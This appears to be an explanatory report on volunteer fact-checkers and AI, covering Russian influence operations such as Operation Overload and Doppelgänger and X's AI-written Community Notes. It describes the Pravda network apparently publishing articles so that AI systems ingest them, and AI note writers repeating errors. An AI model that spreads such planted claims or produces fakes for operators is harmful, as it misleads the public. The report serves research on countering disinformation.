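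Exposure can even help operators impress their employers. Lyndell's *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (2026) draws on hacked correspondence from the Agency for Social Design, the Moscow contractor behind the Doppelgänger operation. After American politicians repeated a false story that Ukraine's president had bought yachts, staff collected both the reposts and the debunks in a folder for Russia's Presidential Administration as evidence of their work. In a Lawfare podcast about an earlier leak from the operation, the political scientist Thomas Rid described a feedback loop in which alarm about a threat makes it more significant. Lyndell judges that Doppelgänger has had more failures than successes, so its funders may have received an exaggerated account of its success.

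Volunteers have a reason to report how many people saw a campaign as well as what it claimed. A report that 50 fake accounts reached almost nobody gives an operator little to boast about. It may also interest fewer journalists, which is a problem for a group that depends on press coverage.

### Threats, fatigue, money and data

Tracking propagandists can be dangerous. After the Finnish journalist Jessikka Aro began investigating Russian troll factories in 2014, trolls sent her rape and death threats and messages in which they pretended to be her dead father. Klečková found that Czech and Slovak elves stay anonymous because they fear for their jobs, reputations and safety. Baltic elves work more openly because most of the public and the political class there support them. Kartous, who uses his real name, received some threats but far more offers of help. Anonymity also makes it harder for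 volunteers to work with the state or receive credit.

Boredom may drive away more volunteers than threats do. Most elves do analytical work that becomes monotonous, and they rarely learn whether it had any effect. One told Klečková that it "feels like playing tennis against the wall". Some elves think payment would weaken their strongest contrast with the Kremlin's paid trolls, while others doubt that unpaid volunteers can last. As a compromise, Klečková suggests that supporters pay for software and security tools.

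Antibot4Navalny's leader complained that most news outlets want researchers' findings without paying for them. The group spent most of its time collecting data on the bots' nightly activity, which it could not afford to automate. Machine learning had helped until Twitter ended free access to its data. When The Record interviewed the leader, the group had spent no time for several months on exposing new networks or building automated detectors.

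## What cheap AI content does to human checking

AI has made false text, images and video almost free to produce, but checking them still takes people's time. Most fakes get almost no audience and volunteers can ignore them, so volume becomes a serious problem mainly when operators make many different versions of a story and each version reaches a moderate audience. Some operations have published several times as much since adopting AI, but there is little sign that the extra output reached many more real people. Most of this evidence comes from case reports.

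### The cost of a fake and the cost of a check

Before Germany's state elections in September 2026, fake videos on X falsely linked Stehr, a Left Party candidate in Saxony-Anhalt, to murder, sex parties and a grading scandal. Making such a video can take minutes with AI, but to check the claims, fact-checkers at the German broadcaster DW had to contact both the police, who confirmed that Stehr was not suspected of murder, and Bauhaus University Weimar, which had no reports of the parties or the scandal.

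AI also defeats some of the quickest checks, such as reverse image search, because newly generated footage has no original to find. The search does work on reused footage, as it did with a 2024 video that carried Euronews branding and claimed a Ukrainian beauty salon in Poland was exposing clients to mosquito bites to help them lose weight. An article carried by Nordot explains that a reverse image search traced the footage to a 2021 YouTube video of a woman's arrest in Gdansk.

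Professional fact-checking is not growing to match the supply of cheap AI content. The International Fact-Checking Network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026) draws on a survey of 141 organizations in 71 countries. According to Poynter's *International Fact-Checking Day*, the survey found that layoffs rose and coverage narrowed in 2025, although fact-checkers reached more people. The cutbacks also affect volunteers, because their notes and replies often rely on professional work.

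Human attention limits how many crowdsourced notes can get a decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters give 10,000 ratings a day and the algorithm needs at least 10 to decide on a note. At most 10,000 ÷ 10 = 1,000 notes can then get a decision each day. That is enough if 500 false posts appear each day with one proposed note each. If operators use AI to publish 10,000 false posts a day, at most a tenth of the notes can get a decision.

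The real limit would be lower. Under X's main scoring formula, a note with an average remaining approval of 0.6 needs 18 ratings, which would cut the maximum to 555 notes a day. Raters also have to concentrate on the same notes. If they spread 10,000 ratings evenly over 10,000 notes, each note gets one rating and none gets a decision. A flood could therefore reduce the number of published notes even if raters rated as much as before. AI note writers can propose more notes, but the limit stays the same as long as humans do the rating.

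### Why the number of posts can mislead

Readers see only a small part of what operators publish. If a few posts get most of the views, volunteers can check those and ignore the rest. In each of the following invented cases, false posts get 10 million views in a day, and raters settle notes on the 1,000 most viewed posts:

| False posts | Views per post | Share of views on posts that raters can cover |
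|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20,000 each | 100% |
| 10,000 | 90,000 each for 100 posts, about 100 each for the rest | 91% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 each | 10% |

Publishing 20 times as many posts barely helps operators if 100 posts get most of the views. But if every post gets 1,000 views, volunteers miss 90% of the audience, and no post is big enough to stand out.

Picking out the most viewed posts is hard in practice because half of a typical post's reposts come within about five hours, so volunteers have to guess which new posts will spread. Operators can't predict this either, which gives them a reason to make more. If one fake in 1,000 takes off, an operator who makes 100 a month waits ten months on average for a success, while one who makes 10,000 gets about ten a month. Volunteers could easily correct ten viral posts a month if they noticed them in time.

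Exact copies take volunteers little work, because one note or one Cofacts reply can cover many of them. AI lets operators change the wording, picture and language each time, so matching software may fail to link the versions, and people have to judge each one separately. For example, a false story about a bank failure could become a different video for every town, each showing a local branch and reaching a few thousand viewers.

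The Russian operation Stop News reached a moderate audience. OpenAI (2025) examined its "Newstop Africa" channels, which used an AI newsreader. The YouTube channel listed about 255,000 views across 50 videos, or 5,100 per video. Volunteers would have needed up to 50 separate checks to cover an audience that one popular post can reach. On X, the operation's main account had 172 followers, and none of its posts got more than four retweets. OpenAI saw no evidence that the videos had spread further through resharing or news coverage.

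### The dispute over volume

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They said a lack of supply had never limited misinformation, since there was already far more than anyone could read, most people saw little of it, and the minority who wanted it could easily find it. They also doubted that better fakes would change much, because people could already make convincing ones with older tools and AI could also improve reliable news. They saw little evidence that personalized messages persuade people much more than general ones. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay reviewed the 2024 elections and found little support for predictions that AI would disrupt them.

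In KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, said AI helps operators produce more content and translate it better. He said it does not solve their main problem, which is getting that content in front of people in a credible way.

Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to help with distribution too. They agree that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but attribute this partly to human operators being expensive and slow to learn from their results. AI agents could test many versions of a message and repeat what works. AI personas could spread the message through communities that trust them. Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional, and expect some resistance from users who distrust unverified content and turn to established outlets.

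Large volumes of AI content could also matter even if no one reads them. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. Gilbert, in *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, cites an American Sunlight Project estimate that Russian networks produce at least 3 million AI-generated articles a year. Simon and colleagues' argument about limited human attention does not apply to software, which can process far more text than people can. Volunteers who correct social media posts would probably never see these articles, although they might see a chatbot repeat the claims.

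The dispute over human audiences is about whether AI makes it easier to win attention as well as to produce content. If the sceptics are right, an operation that publishes four times as much should gain few extra viewers. If Schroeder and colleagues are right, its audience should eventually grow, especially as operators learn from responses. The available cases mostly support the sceptics, but they may leave out the most capable operations, since AI personas that varied their behavior would be harder to detect.

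### Operation Overload

Operation Overload is the wider campaign that includes Matryoshka, the Russian network that asks fact-checkers to verify its own fakes. The Finnish company CheckFirst named it in June 2024, after finding that the posts on X were only part of the campaign. Researchers now often use the two names interchangeably.

The operators make a fake report, often with a real news organization's logo, and post it on Telegram, X and websites they control. They then email newsrooms and fact-checkers, posing as concerned citizens who want it checked, with links to several copies that make the story look widespread. If a fact-checker publishes a debunk, new readers see the story, even if the headline calls it fake.

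The tactic worked at first. CheckFirst's first report found that the campaign had targeted over 800 organizations with nearly 2,400 tweets and more than 200 emails. Fact-checkers had published more than 250 articles mentioning the fakes. The researchers counted 230 separate fakes between July 2023 and June 2024, so there was roughly one article for each fake.

Gilbert reports that CheckFirst and its partner, Reset Tech, counted 587 fakes in the eight months from September 2024, most of them made with AI. That is about 73 a month, up from 19 a month in the first period. The number of videos rose from 150 to 367. The operators used publicly available image and voice generators, including Flux, a German company's image model, and did not seem to have built any tools of their own. In one video, cloned audio made Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, appear to urge Germans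 to riot and vote for the far right. The original footage showed Bourdon discussing a science prize.

The researchers attribute the increase to free AI tools. This is plausible, but the operators may also have had more staff or money, and outsiders can't separate these causes. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) reports that Russia-linked operations in general similarly rely on commercially available AI. It finds that AI makes them cheaper and larger, but that Russia's AI capabilities fall short of its ambitions.

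### How the emails affected fact-checkers

In its third report, from June 2025, CheckFirst counted more than 700 emails since September 2024. Gilbert gives a figure of up to 170,000 emails sent to more than 240 recipients. The two figures probably describe the same messages. CheckFirst had obtained a list of about 245 targeted addresses, according to the Canadian science news site Pieuvre. Sending 700 emails to each address would make 171,500, so Gilbert's figure seems to be based on the assumption that every address received every email.

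For one newsroom, that would mean about three emails a day. A fact-checker would need three hours a day to spend an hour on each, but three minutes if they recognized the pattern and deleted each email after a minute.

Fact-checkers in southeastern Europe describe moving from the first situation towards the second. In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, Jordi Ilić of the Croatian outlet Faktograf says his team first thought the emails were genuine. Fact-checkers later noticed that the messages were always in English, had similar alarmed wording and contained many links. They warned each other, shared examples with researchers and learned to ignore the emails. This evidence shows how recognizing a campaign can replace hundreds of separate checks, though it comes from interviews with a few organizations, not records of how they spent their time.

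The recognition depended partly on the operators' carelessness. The researchers found that AI had not written the emails, although it had produced most of the fakes attached to them. A language model could give each email a different style, sender and local language. Volunteers who accept public requests, such as those at Cofacts, would find these varied messages harder to filter out, because ignoring them would risk ignoring real users.

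### How far Overload's fakes spread

Real people seem to have seen few of the fakes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research group, examined about 300 accounts from the second quarter of 2025 in *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025). X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% the quarter before, and TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90%. The remaining posts drew no notable engagement from real users, and posts on Bluesky averaged less than one like.

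Some accounts did record high view counts. Gilbert reports that 13 TikTok accounts drew 3 million views before the platform acted, and one account in ISD's sample had almost 300,000. But ISD also found TikTok accounts with more likes than views, which usually means the engagement is faked. Drudge Retort's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that found bots were still inflating the view counts of the campaign's videos before the US midterm elections. High view counts are therefore weak evidence of a large audience, and they can mislead volunteers who use them to decide what to check first.

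The campaign remained active throughout 2026. It entered Hungary's election campaign with five known videos, which EDMO's *The Matryoshkas operation has been activated* described as not very alarming. It was much busier in Germany, where Antibot4Navalny had found at least 49 fake videos and 12 fake newspaper covers by early July (Euronews, 2026). Some played on resentment between eastern and western Germans, including one cover that claimed the "West hates the East".

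*Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026) documented 141 different videos about the German elections between June 30 and August 28, or about 70 a month for one country's elections. The entire campaign averaged 46 a month in 2024 and 2025. The counting methods differ, but output does not appear to have fallen. The videos falsely accused 53 politicians of offenses such as murder, corruption and fraud, or of addiction. This resembles the many-variants problem, because clearing one local candidate of a false accusation does not clear the next.

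Volunteers can still use one fact to reject many of these videos. If a clip carries the logo of a news outlet that never published it, volunteers can tell it is fake without investigating the accusation. But the fact that *Der Spiegel* never reported a murder doesn't prove that the candidate is innocent, so a candidate who faces a damaging rumor may still need the slower check of the accusation itself.

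Researchers disagree about how much publicity to give the campaign. ISD recommends reporting on it only if it gains real engagement, changes its tactics or yields data that could help users and platforms detect it. CheckFirst advises journalists to describe the whole campaign instead of debunking isolated fakes. In 2026 Antibot4Navalny gave its data on the German videos to news organizations, which covered them widely, and Germany's domestic intelligence service issued a warning. That coverage may have prepared voters, but it also gave the operators the attention they wanted. ISD also published an analysis of the German campaign, *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026).

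### What AI added to other operations

The best evidence on what an operation gains from AI comes from a Russian-linked propaganda site that began using it in 2023. In a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study, Wack and colleagues compared the site's articles from before and after the change. The site published more, and PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports that the range of topics nearly doubled. The wider range may have made the site look more like a normal news outlet.

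The researchers also randomly assigned 880 American adults to read articles from before or after the change. All the articles were about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which kept the topic constant. Both groups agreed with the articles about equally often and found the site about equally credible, so the site's operators gained volume without losing persuasiveness. The before-and-after comparison covers one site, and its output might have grown for other reasons. The experiment measured how people reacted to the articles, but not how many would have found the site.

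OpenAI's cases allow a rough comparison between how operators used AI and how far their material spread:

| Operation | Known uses of AI | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Internal reports, fake leaked documents, scripts for audio clips | Category Five, with fact-checks and official denials |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Improving articles, pitches to editors, batches of comments | Category Four, with almost 100 articles but little response to the comments |
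| Burke Institute (Russia) | Social media posts | Low Category Three, with relatively small audiences |
| Data center comments (China) | Online comments | No evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operation |

The operations that spread furthest did not rely on mass-produced posts. In most cases OpenAI did not see Dark Clark's operators use its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and left the research to the front's local employees. Antoniuk reports that one of the outlets that ran the Iranian operators' articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators' mass-produced comments got few likes or replies.

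OpenAI concluded that both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before generative AI, and that AI made some of the work easier. Both succeeded by gaining the trust of people who had audiences, which supports Nimmo's view that distribution is the harder problem. Johnson notes that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks score above a 1 or 2 out of 6. However, OpenAI sees only what operators do with its own models. The operators may have made other content elsewhere, and those who run AI models on their own computers would not appear in its reports.

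Operators could also produce huge volumes before AI. In October 2026 Doppelgänger, the Russian operation that copies news sites, used more than 1,000 accounts to produce an estimated 150,000 quote-posts in three days. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) reports that the accounts added no text and only reposted messages from about 50 fake personas into unrelated conversations, where keyword searches would miss them. By October 10, X's suspensions had cut the visible quote-posts to about 38,000, and each post drew little real engagement.

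Volunteers would have had to debunk about 50 original posts and three copied news sites in that campaign, not 150,000 claims. If AI had written a different message for every account, they could have faced thousands of messages. Alethea also warns that the fake articles are in Google's search index, so chatbots may cite them in answers about the elections.

AI-made fakes sometimes spread widely. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) lists the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe, based on reports from fact-checkers across the continent. Two involve AI-generated content, one about floods in Nepal and Tibet and the other about Ukrainians forcibly taken to the front. The other three, including a claim about immigrant women queuing for free childcare in Amsterdam, are listed only as misleading content. EDMO does not attribute the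 stories to particular operations, but the list suggests that false stories can reach a large audience without AI.

### Wikipedia's rule for fast rejection

Wikipedia's volunteers face the same imbalance. Anyone can ask a chatbot for an article and submit it within a minute, while an editor needs much longer to check its claims and sources. Editors normally discuss a disputed article for about a week before an administrator deletes it. In August 2025 editors of the English-language Wikipedia adopted a rule, known as G15, that lets administrators skip the discussion if a page was evidently written by a language model and nobody properly reviewed it. The page must show at least one clear sign:

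- text meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on";
- references that do not exist, for example books with invalid identification numbers;
- citations that make no sense, such as a paper about beetles in an article on computer science.

An editor can check most of these signs in seconds. For example, a formula determines the last digit of a 13-digit book number (ISBN) from the other 12, so a randomly invented number has only a one in ten chance of being valid. More importantly, the editor only has to show that the submitter did not check the article, and does not have to find out whether it is true.

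Because administrators can act so quickly, the rule relies on signs that a human writer would almost never leave. Bland or promotional prose is not enough, since many people write that way. In March 2026 the editors prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite article text, except for light copyediting of an editor's own writing and help with translation. This ban is harder to enforce because it also covers text without obvious traces, and the editors warn in the guideline against punishing people for writing style alone.

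A careful operator can get around G15 by deleting the chatbot's remarks and citing real sources, but that takes human time for every article, which removes much of the advantage of using AI. G15 will become less effective as models make fewer obvious mistakes. It would also have done little against the Burke Institute, whose website was full of genuine academic work under false names.

Social media platforms could not simply copy Wikipedia's rule. Wikipedia expects authors to support what they write, so it can reject an article for a fake reference. People who post on X do not have to cite anything, so volunteers there usually have to show that a claim is misleading.

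## AI systems that write notes for volunteers to rate

Volunteers can use AI too, and X's Community Notes is the largest test of how well that works. Since September 2025, language-model programs called AI note writers have proposed notes alongside human contributors, and by mid-2026 they wrote more than half of the notes X published. Raters like these notes at least as much as human ones. There is little evidence on whether the notes are accurate, and none on how they perform against identified influence operations. Because only people may rate notes, the number of ratings now limits the system more than the number of notes.

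Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of them X staff, argued in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that people trust notes because of who judges them, regardless of who drafts them. They therefore proposed that language models could write notes as long as only human raters with varied views decided which ones appeared. X authorized AI note writers in July 2025 and admitted the first on September 2.

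### From a user's request to a proposed note

Human contributors can write about any post. AI note writers have to choose from lists, called feeds, that X compiles from users' behavior. Users can request a note on a post, or they can signal doubt indirectly, for example by asking X's chatbot, "@grok is this true?" Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe four feeds. A post enters the largest feed after one indirect signal and moves to smaller ones as requests accumulate. The last column uses posts that received a published human note as a check on what each feed misses:

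| Feed | Posts per day | Median age of posts on arrival | Share of posts with a published human note that the feed included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

The small feed has the highest share of misleading posts, but by the time a post appears there, it has typically received more than half of its reposts. Posts reach the largest feed sooner, but the AI writer has to search through many more that need no note.

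All four feeds depend on a user noticing a post, and they favor posts that many people see. An operation that spreads one story across thousands of little-seen versions would probably keep most of those versions out of the feeds.

The writer's operator decides what happens next. X runs its own program, the Community Writer, and has published its code. Miller and all five colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X, so their paper is a company's account of its own product. The Community Writer works in five steps:

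1. A prediction model uses a post's content, author and early engagement to estimate whether raters would approve a note on it. In the largest feed, it discards 83% of posts.
2. Two versions of Grok search the web and X and draft up to three notes each. X trained one of them on past notes and ratings. Either version can also conclude that the post needs no note or that there is too little evidence.
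3. Filters reject weak drafts. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, and another looks for mistakes that raters recently punished. A third compares screenshots of the cited sources with the images in the post.
4. Human contributors rate the notes that remain, under the same scoring rules that apply to notes by people.
5. Another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

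In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts. It discarded five out of six and submitted about 40,000 to volunteer raters, who approved about 3,600.

Each step selects for notes that raters will approve, and these are not necessarily notes on the most harmful posts. The prediction model also discards some posts that deserve a note. In the largest feed, it cut coverage of posts with a published human note from 73.4% to 55.8%.

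### The entry test and the quota

Anyone with a verified phone number and email address can build an AI note writer, but it must pass an automatic test before volunteers see its notes. X checks its 50 most recent trial notes:

- At least 95% must contain links that work.
- A classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.
- A model trained on past ratings scores how directly each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

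The test checks the form and tone of the trial notes, but X does not check whether they are true. A working link may not support the note. Of the 65 accounts that started, only five failed the quality checks. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but never submitted a note for rating, and the remaining 32 submitted at least one.

X then limits how many notes each writer can submit per day according to its hit rate, which is the number of published notes minus the number of rejected ones, divided by all its notes. The main calculation ignores undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a writer does not lose quota for choosing posts that few people see. A writer with 100 counted notes, of which raters approved 15 and rejected five, has a hit rate of (15 − 5) ÷ 100 = 10%. New writers start with ten notes a day, and the limit then rises steeply:

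| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Published minus rejected notes per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

A writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can therefore contribute 20 times as much. Human writers have no such quota. On notes with enough ratings, they average a 10.4% approval rate and a 9.0% rejection rate, which makes their hit rate 1.4%. An AI writer with that hit rate would get only the normal minimum of five notes a day. If raters reject eight of an AI writer's last ten decided notes, X cuts that writer's limit to two notes a day.

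The quota stops bad writers from flooding volunteers with notes, but it also gives operators a reason to avoid divisive subjects. A writer that proposes accurate notes on posts where raters rarely agree will lose quota to one that sticks to easy corrections.

### How much AI writers have added

Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published notes, which drew 55% of all views of published notes. It used 22% of the ratings. By these figures, other writers, human and AI, needed almost four times as many ratings per published note.

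*AI Writers on Community Notes*, an outside analysis by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found a similar gap among AI writers in general. From September 2025 to March 2026, volunteers gave 304 ratings for each published AI note and 908 for each published human note. But about 18% of human notes argued that a post was not misleading, a type of note that AI writers cannot submit, and human contributors also wrote on posts that nobody had flagged. The gap therefore does not mean that an AI note on the same post as a human note would need a third of the ratings.

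The number of notes published per day, counting all writers, rose by 86% between the four weeks before the launch and the four weeks to September 20, 2026. AI writers may not account for the whole increase, because X made other changes during that year, including adding the second scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings. If all the additional notes were on misleading posts that would otherwise have had none, the estimated 1.6% cut in reposts across posts with proposed notes would become about 3%. Notes that appeared sooner would reduce reposts further.

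It is harder to determine whether AI notes add to human work or replace it. Of the posts with a published note in June, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues infer that human contributors saw the AI note, found it good enough and did not write another. Some of them might have written a note if the AI had not done so first. However, the R Street Institute found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output rose from 93 notes in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026. The June figures imply that writers other than the Community Writer, including other AI writers, still proposed roughly 58,000 notes in four weeks.

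AI has made writing notes faster but hasn't made rating them much faster. Where the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But the R Street Institute found that the median time to a decision was 6.0 hours for notes written by AI and 6.3 hours for notes written by people. A post that reaches the largest feed after three hours would get its note after about nine hours, when most of its reposts have already happened.

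### AI and human notes on the same posts

AI and human note writers may choose different posts, so comparing all their notes doesn't isolate the quality of the writing. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026, using Grok for research and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for writing. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. Li and Bakker work at MIT and controlled the experiment, although Li also led the proposal written with X staff.

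The direct comparison favored people, partly because their notes usually came first. Where a post had both kinds, 66% of the human notes were older, and older notes collect more ratings. To remove this advantage, the researchers recalculated the note scores using only people who had rated every note on a post:

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
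| Published | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rejected | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average note score, all raters | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average note score, raters who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The last difference is statistically significant but small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were identical 71.0% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%.

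Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave AI notes a higher share of helpful ratings. After adjusting for differences between individual notes and raters, Li and Bakker estimated that neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language.

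Raters' main complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. On posts with both AI and human notes, raters who criticized a note chose "not needed" 36.6% of the time for AI notes and 25.7% for human ones. They often chose it for AI notes because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. The R Street Institute found the same problem across all AI writers. It counted 277,282 "not needed" ratings in seven months and estimated that volunteers spent 6,900 hours on them.

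### Posts with AI-generated content

The AI writer had its largest advantage on health claims and conspiracy theories, and little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker explain that their writer did well where authoritative sources already existed. The writer had no specialized tools for detecting fakes, such as reverse image search or Google's SynthID.

This exception matters because operations like Overload now rely on AI-generated images and video. A note about an old vaccine myth can cite decades of research, but a note about a new video accusing a local candidate of murder may have nothing to cite until a reporter has checked with the police.

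Renée DiResta, who studies election rumors, had the same difficulty with an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterm elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. Election officials may explain an incident on Facebook, where a person can read the post but the program cannot. On election day they are usually too busy to publish anything. The program often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker, so a shortage of professional reporting limits AI writers as well as volunteers.

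The R Street Institute is more optimistic and suggests that AI has a natural advantage in spotting altered images. It found that 39.4% of notes by AI writers labeled the post as containing manipulated media, compared with 13.3% of notes by people. But the study did not check whether the images were altered, so the labels show only what the writers alleged. Li and Bakker's ratings are better evidence, though they come from one writer, and a writer with better detection tools might do well on posts with altered images.

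### Collaborative Notes

X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which launched on February 5, 2026. When a contributor with a good record of writing notes flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to revise it. The process can repeat until the note's status has stayed the same for two weeks.

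*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined every collaborative note up to May 5, 2026, covering 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim, and 21% discussed whether the post needed a note at all. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticized a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a personal value judgment. Nearly 5% of suggestions objected to the use of AI, and Grok almost never acted on them.

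The feedback raised the average note score between the first draft and the final version, though individual notes often got worse before they improved. Notes that went through more revisions improved more. A suggestion that challenged the draft's claims was associated with a gain of 0.085, about a fifth of the 0.40 a note needs for publication.

Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes were published, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. The median collaborative note had five raters, even counting everyone who rated any version, compared with 12 for AI-only notes and 23 for human notes. Each revision counts as a new note and starts with no ratings, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. A revision can therefore improve a note's text but make it less likely to be published.

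The system also attracted few new people. Most of its raters were long-standing contributors, and 83% had already earned the right to write notes. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings over to later versions and notifying people when a note they rated has changed. The low publication rate may also reflect harder posts, since 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note had no other proposed note.

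### Ratings as the scarce resource

Before AI could write notes, volunteers could contribute most by finding misleading posts, researching them and writing corrections. A program can now do much of this for thousands of posts a day. Volunteers are still needed to judge whether each note is right, whether its sources support it and whether the post needs correcting. Rating a note takes less time than writing one, but it can be duller, and a single rating rarely determines the outcome.

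In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings that a note generally needs for publication. The R Street Institute identified 7,040 AI notes that had received too few ratings, and estimated that 6,193 of them would win approval if enough volunteers rated them. Publishing those notes would have roughly doubled the number of published AI notes in its data.

The estimate is probably too high. It assumes that unrated notes are as good as the ones that got a decision, but people choose what to rate and may skip notes that are weak, boring or hard to check. Wack and colleagues' study of vaccine posts found that raters avoided difficult claims. More drafts would not solve that problem, so Laprevotte focuses on getting more of the existing good notes published.

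The R Street Institute recommends sending raters first to notes from writers with a good record. This would use volunteers' time better, but it would favor established writers, the largest of which now belongs to X. It would also steer raters towards subjects they already agree on. The quota and the Community Writer's deletion model save ratings in a similar way and also tend to favor easy corrections.

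People may also stop rating. Li and colleagues warned that volunteers could lose their sense of ownership if AI did most of the writing, and that losing writers might eventually reduce the number of raters. Miller and colleagues expect the opposite, because raters enjoy seeing a note they supported go public and fewer of their ratings would be wasted. Neither study measured whether raters stayed longer or left sooner after AI writers arrived.

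### Whether it is still a community effort

AI writers soon produced a large share of Community Notes. Mantzarlis reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (November 2025) that a single AI account had written 1,143 notes in about 80 days, more than twice as many as the next contributor. Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of published notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to the news site Indicator, which described them as anonymous bots that had taken over fact-checking on X.

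At the time it was not clear who ran most of these accounts. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, written with two Indicator journalists, reports that X operated the six accounts that use the Community Writer. In September 2026 those accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all published notes. Twitter had created the program partly so that users rather than the company would decide what counted as misinformation. DiResta argues that X has taken back much of that power.

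X's defenders answer that the company still cannot publish a note without approval from raters who usually disagree with each other. The code and ratings are public, anyone can run a competing AI writer, and user requests determine which posts enter the feeds. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes at X, told Indicator that the growing number of published AI notes shows people value them. Miller and colleagues say the Community Writer uses the same public interface and quota rules as every other AI writer.

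The same rules apply to every writer, but some still have an advantage. Outsiders have to pay for Grok or for automated access to posts on X, while X's engineers do not. The Community Writer submitted about 1,400 notes a day in June, nearly three times the maximum for one account, by running several accounts. DiResta notes that X's writers submit the first note on 90% of posts that another AI writer also covers, although only about 9% of their notes are published, no better than other leading AI writers.

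Raters can only judge notes that someone has proposed, so whoever writes half of the notes has considerable influence over which claims get corrected, even if every published note is fair. X's AI writer could avoid posts by people the company favors, or X could change it or shut it down, and users might not notice what was missing. These studies contain no evidence that X has steered its writer this way. Human contributors can still fill gaps, as they did on the 30% of noted posts that no AI writer covered.

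So volunteers still decide which notes appear, but they have much less say in which claims get examined. This may be an acceptable trade for a volunteer who wants more corrections published, but it is a more serious change for someone who joined to keep a company from choosing which claims to challenge.

### Shared errors

Human contributors tend to make different mistakes from one another, but if one model writes half the notes, a single fault can affect thousands of them. The Community Writer uses versions of Grok both to write notes and to reject weak ones, so a misconception in the model could pass through both steps. Li and Bakker's AI writer also relied on Grok for research, and 2.6% of human notes in their data linked to Grok's answers. Notes that seem to confirm each other independently may therefore come from the same source.

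An influence operation could plant false material where language models will find it. The Pravda network already seems to publish for that purpose. If Grok used a planted article as evidence, the same error could appear in notes on many posts, each with a working link and neutral wording.

Raters catch some errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, apparently without accounting for his second term. Raters did not approve it, or another AI note that wrongly said an MSNBC clip of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston in October 2025 was from 2017. But contributors could see the proposed note about the protest, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false claim in a post that was later deleted. An unpublished note can therefore spread misinformation, and people running influence operations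 could circulate such screenshots deliberately.

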